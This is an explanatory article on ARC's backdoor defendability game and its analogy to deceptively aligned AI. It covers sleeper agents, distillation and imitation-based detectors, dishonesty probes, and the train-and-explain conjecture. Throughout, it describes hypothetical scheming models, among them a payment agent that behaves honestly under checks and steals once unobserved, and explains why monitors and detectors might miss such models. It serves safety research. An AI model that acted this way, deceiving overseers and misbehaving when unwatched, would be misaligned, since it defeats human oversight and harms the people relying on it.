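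Nobody has proved that a neural network's activations are linked to an input's rarity the way leaf depth is in a decision tree. If efficient obfuscation exists, an efficient detector can't rely on such a link for every circuit, so a proof that anomaly detectors work would have to use some property of ordinarily trained networks.

The year trigger also breaks a rule of the defendability game, which requires the trigger to be drawn at random from inputs that the defender can sample. If a buyer has only prompts from 2023, the suspect model will answer them all with secure code. Fresh models trained on those answers would probably write secure code for 2024 prompts too, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

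## The analogy with deceptively aligned models

In every case so far, somebody planted the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because backdoors resemble a failure that can occur without an attacker. A developer might train a model honestly on clean data and still end up with one that behaves well only while it sees signs of being in training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this deceptive alignment in 2019, and researchers also call it scheming. In ARC's description, the model reasons about its training objective and performs well unless there are clues that it has left training.

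Suppose the bank gives up on Snoogle and trains its own AI agent to make payments. Staff check every payment during training and find nothing wrong. An honest agent would produce that record, but so would an agent that wants to accumulate money and has worked out that staff will retrain it if it steals. The second agent starts stealing once it concludes that nobody is checking. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example with a simpler cue, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

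Training could strengthen such a goal. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano points out that AI systems can already detect when they are being evaluated. A model with the goal of being deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned. If training happened to push a capable model towards ambitious long-term goals, further training would therefore reinforce those goals.

### Training in the attacker's role

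The analogy matches the parts of the defendability game as follows:

| Defendability game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Input distribution D | The inputs the model meets in training |
| Original function f | A fully cooperative model |
| Backdoored function f\* | The deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x\* | An input on which the model stops cooperating |
| Attacker | The training process |
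| Defender | The developer, who can monitor the model in use or modify it |

Gradient descent is not an adversary, but the game lets an attacker choose D and f because the researchers wanted to assume as little as possible about either. However, an attacker with no constraints always wins, and ARC acknowledges that any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

### Why training should keep misbehaviour rare

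The statistical theorem gives the defender high confidence when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC argues that this is a reasonable assumption for a deceptive model, because training would remove misbehaviour that occurred more often. ARC takes d to be about the number of parameters and assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to it.

Suppose a model has a billion parameters and is trained on 20 examples per parameter. If it misbehaved on one input in 100 million, it would do so about 200 times during training, and training could correct it each time. A deceptive model that survives training must misbehave less often than that.

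The theorem's constants make the argument weaker than it looks. If the model misbehaved about once in the whole run, dε would be 0.05. The proof then guarantees the defender nothing better than guessing, although the best possible confidence could be as high as 97.5%. Guaranteeing 95% confidence by this reasoning would take 300 examples per parameter.

A model that was very good at recognising training would misbehave far less than once per run, so it would easily meet the theorem's condition on ε. But it would also be the least like the attacker in the game.

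### A trigger that the model chooses

The game draws the trigger at random from D. But a deceptive agent stops cooperating on inputs it has identified as unlike its training data, so a random training input is almost never a trigger, and the voting defence is no longer guaranteed to work. ARC concludes that the defence seems to exploit this flaw in the analogy.

If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training new models on that model's answers might do so again. Most of the new models could then agree with the suspect model on the trigger, so the suspect model would pass the vote.

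Experiments on distillation give some support to both sides. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* found that most existing backdoors don't pass from a teacher to a student trained on harmless data, because their trigger words rarely occur in ordinary text. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits, including broad misalignment, from lists of numbers alone. Anthropic reports that this transfer fails when teacher and student have different base models. A defender could prevent it by starting from another base model, but the new model might still become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

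*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a related defence. It trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then flags prompts on which the two models' activations differ. A planted backdoor has to stay hidden on harmless text, so the reference model learns almost nothing about it.

Deceptive reasoning might not stay idle in this way. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu, one of Christiano's co-authors, imagined an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. Throughout training, the answer is no. A reference model that learned to copy the activations might also copy this check.

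Other forms of regularisation replace a strange function with a more normal one, which helps only if the normal function is honest. ARC worries that many regularisers may favour deception, because reasoning about how to achieve a goal is deeper and more general than other strategies.

The Boltzmann strategy could fail if the defender's starting weights favour deceptive functions. Suppose honest and deceptive functions near the suspect are at similar distances from it, but the weights favour the deceptive ones by nine to one. About 90% of draws would then be deceptive, and if those functions all responded to the same trigger, the defender would usually accept that trigger. For deceptive alignment, Christiano and colleagues still consider this strategy more promising than voting.

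### Looking for the reasoning itself

Christiano and colleagues think mechanistic defences, such as their depth check for decision trees, may transfer better because they don't depend on learning. They hope one could spot the mechanism by which a model infers whether it is in training. A defence against deception might exploit a mechanism that is active on the trigger but inactive on most random inputs.

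Xu's example complicates this, because the check runs on every input and only its result changes. A detector that looked for the check would flag every input. It would instead have to find the internal value that represents the result, which could be as hard to isolate as the backdoor in Read's formula.

It is also unclear what should count as unusual. The thieving agent made honest payments for the same reason it later steals, to end up with more money, so a detector that looks for a change of motive will find none. A detector that flags any new way of reaching an answer will also flag honest agents in unfamiliar situations.

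According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The organisation has mostly set it aside for now while it works on explaining why models perform well in training. Others continue to test detectors on backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* lists detecting alignment failures in advanced AI as a long-term aim.

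*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes for dishonesty depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. A deceptive model may have this conflict, but a model that sincerely believes its harmful actions are right might not, so the probes could miss it.

### Obfuscation and the training record

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated circuits used in the impossibility proof. But trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how they compute their answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat obfuscation as a potential obstacle to detecting deceptive alignment.

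Access to the whole training process gives the developer an advantage over the defender in the proof. Christiano and colleagues compare this access to holding the attacker's secret key. In a talk on the paper, Hilton of ARC suggested studying the training data and the model during training to see when the "backdoor" appears.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A defender with the key can compute the original function's answer, but a record of how a deceptive agent was trained doesn't contain an honest agent to compare it with, and the record may be as hard to read as the finished network. On the other hand, the bank that trains its own agent chooses the data and the random numbers, so it doesn't have to worry, as it did with Snoogle, that a secret was already hidden in them.

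### Changing the rules of the game

ARC proposes four alternatives to drawing the trigger at random as ways to give the defender a chance. None seems to have been developed into a formal version of the game by December 2026, but the existing proofs suggest what some of them would change.

If the original function f had to be learned from a dataset, the attacker could no longer choose it freely from the class. If the attacker may alter a fraction of that dataset, this becomes the poisoning problem that Hanneke and colleagues studied. The limit on attackers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* applies to rules taught through labels. It doesn't carry over to deceptive alignment, because no label teaches the bank's agent to steal when nobody is checking.

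**A trigger that is hard to recognise.** The attacker could choose the trigger, provided it satisfied a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. For example, the agent might wait for a set of transactions that matches the records of thousands of other banks, because staff could not easily fake such a set in training. A defender with unlimited time could detect the trigger by checking the condition, as long as ordinary inputs rarely satisfied it.

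Obfuscation would probably still defeat a polynomial-time defender if no efficient test could distinguish these triggers from random inputs. The impossibility proof relies on a random trigger only in its first step, where a trigger that looks random to the defender would work equally well.

Training uses a finite amount of computation, whereas the attacker in the game has unlimited computing power. The impossibility result would still hold if the attacker were restricted to polynomial time, because the attack in its proof is already efficient. A useful limit would have to be much tighter, perhaps close to the amount of computation training actually uses.

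A defender who sees the attacker's computation is meant to represent a developer who observes training. This defender would immediately defeat the attack in the impossibility proof, because the record of the computation would include the key. It is unknown whether seeing the computation would make defence possible in general.

### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC's recent research is closest to the version in which the defender sees the computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a conjecture called "train and explain", with three algorithms:

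1. A training algorithm turns a random seed into a network's weights.
2. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed and a similar computing budget. It follows the training and writes a formal explanation of the structure that training builds into the weights.
3. An estimator uses the weights and the explanation to estimate the network's average output over a set of inputs.

If the output is 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of catastrophe. A developer could estimate it by running the network on k random inputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by k. The conjecture is that the estimator can do at least as well on average in about the same time. If producing the explanation takes as much compute as training the network, the developer needs twice the compute of training alone.

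The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means it may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation gave a reason for the pattern. Similarly, 100 honest payments would not by themselves count as evidence about payments that nobody checks.

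Understanding the structure could also make very rare failures measurable. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

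So far, the strongest results are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrates, in theory and in experiments, a method that beats sampling on wide, fully connected networks with random weights. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The center later wrote that, for identifying the structure that training creates, it did not yet have a single non-trivial example that it fully understood.

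The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, to readers who want to understand the objections. One difficulty is that a model's behaviour depends partly on facts about the world that no analysis of its weights will reveal, such as how often people ask for help with homework. A reply in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that researchers can now treat explaining pure computation as a separate, clean subproblem. The Alignment Research Center also accepts learning about the world from samples, because training may have shaped the model, but not the world, to fool its developers.

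In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He gives less than even odds to the riskier assumption, that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it.

### Whether planted backdoors are too easy

A separate criticism is that experiments such as *Sleeper Agents*, which use planted backdoors to represent deceptive models, do not test whether ordinary training would produce deceptive behaviour.

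Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* points out that planted misbehaviour is sometimes very easy to detect or remove. Anthropic's probes, for example, can detect it, and some smaller sleeper agents lose their backdoors during ordinary further training. Real scheming might be just as easy to remove, but the planted versions might also be too shallow to show whether it is.

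The word "schemer" is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes a model that games its training to gain power later from one that eventually acts to gain power over its developers. The backdoor analogy covers only a schemer's change in behaviour, which a planted backdoor can reproduce without any strategic reasoning during training. A detector that works on the backdoor might therefore be responding to something a real schemer lacks.

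Redwood Research proposes experimenting on habits already deeply ingrained in models, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Researchers would train a model against a few examples of reward hacking, then measure how often it still cheats on other tasks. If it stopped cheating only on close copies of those examples, developers who caught a model scheming a few times could not expect to train the scheming away.
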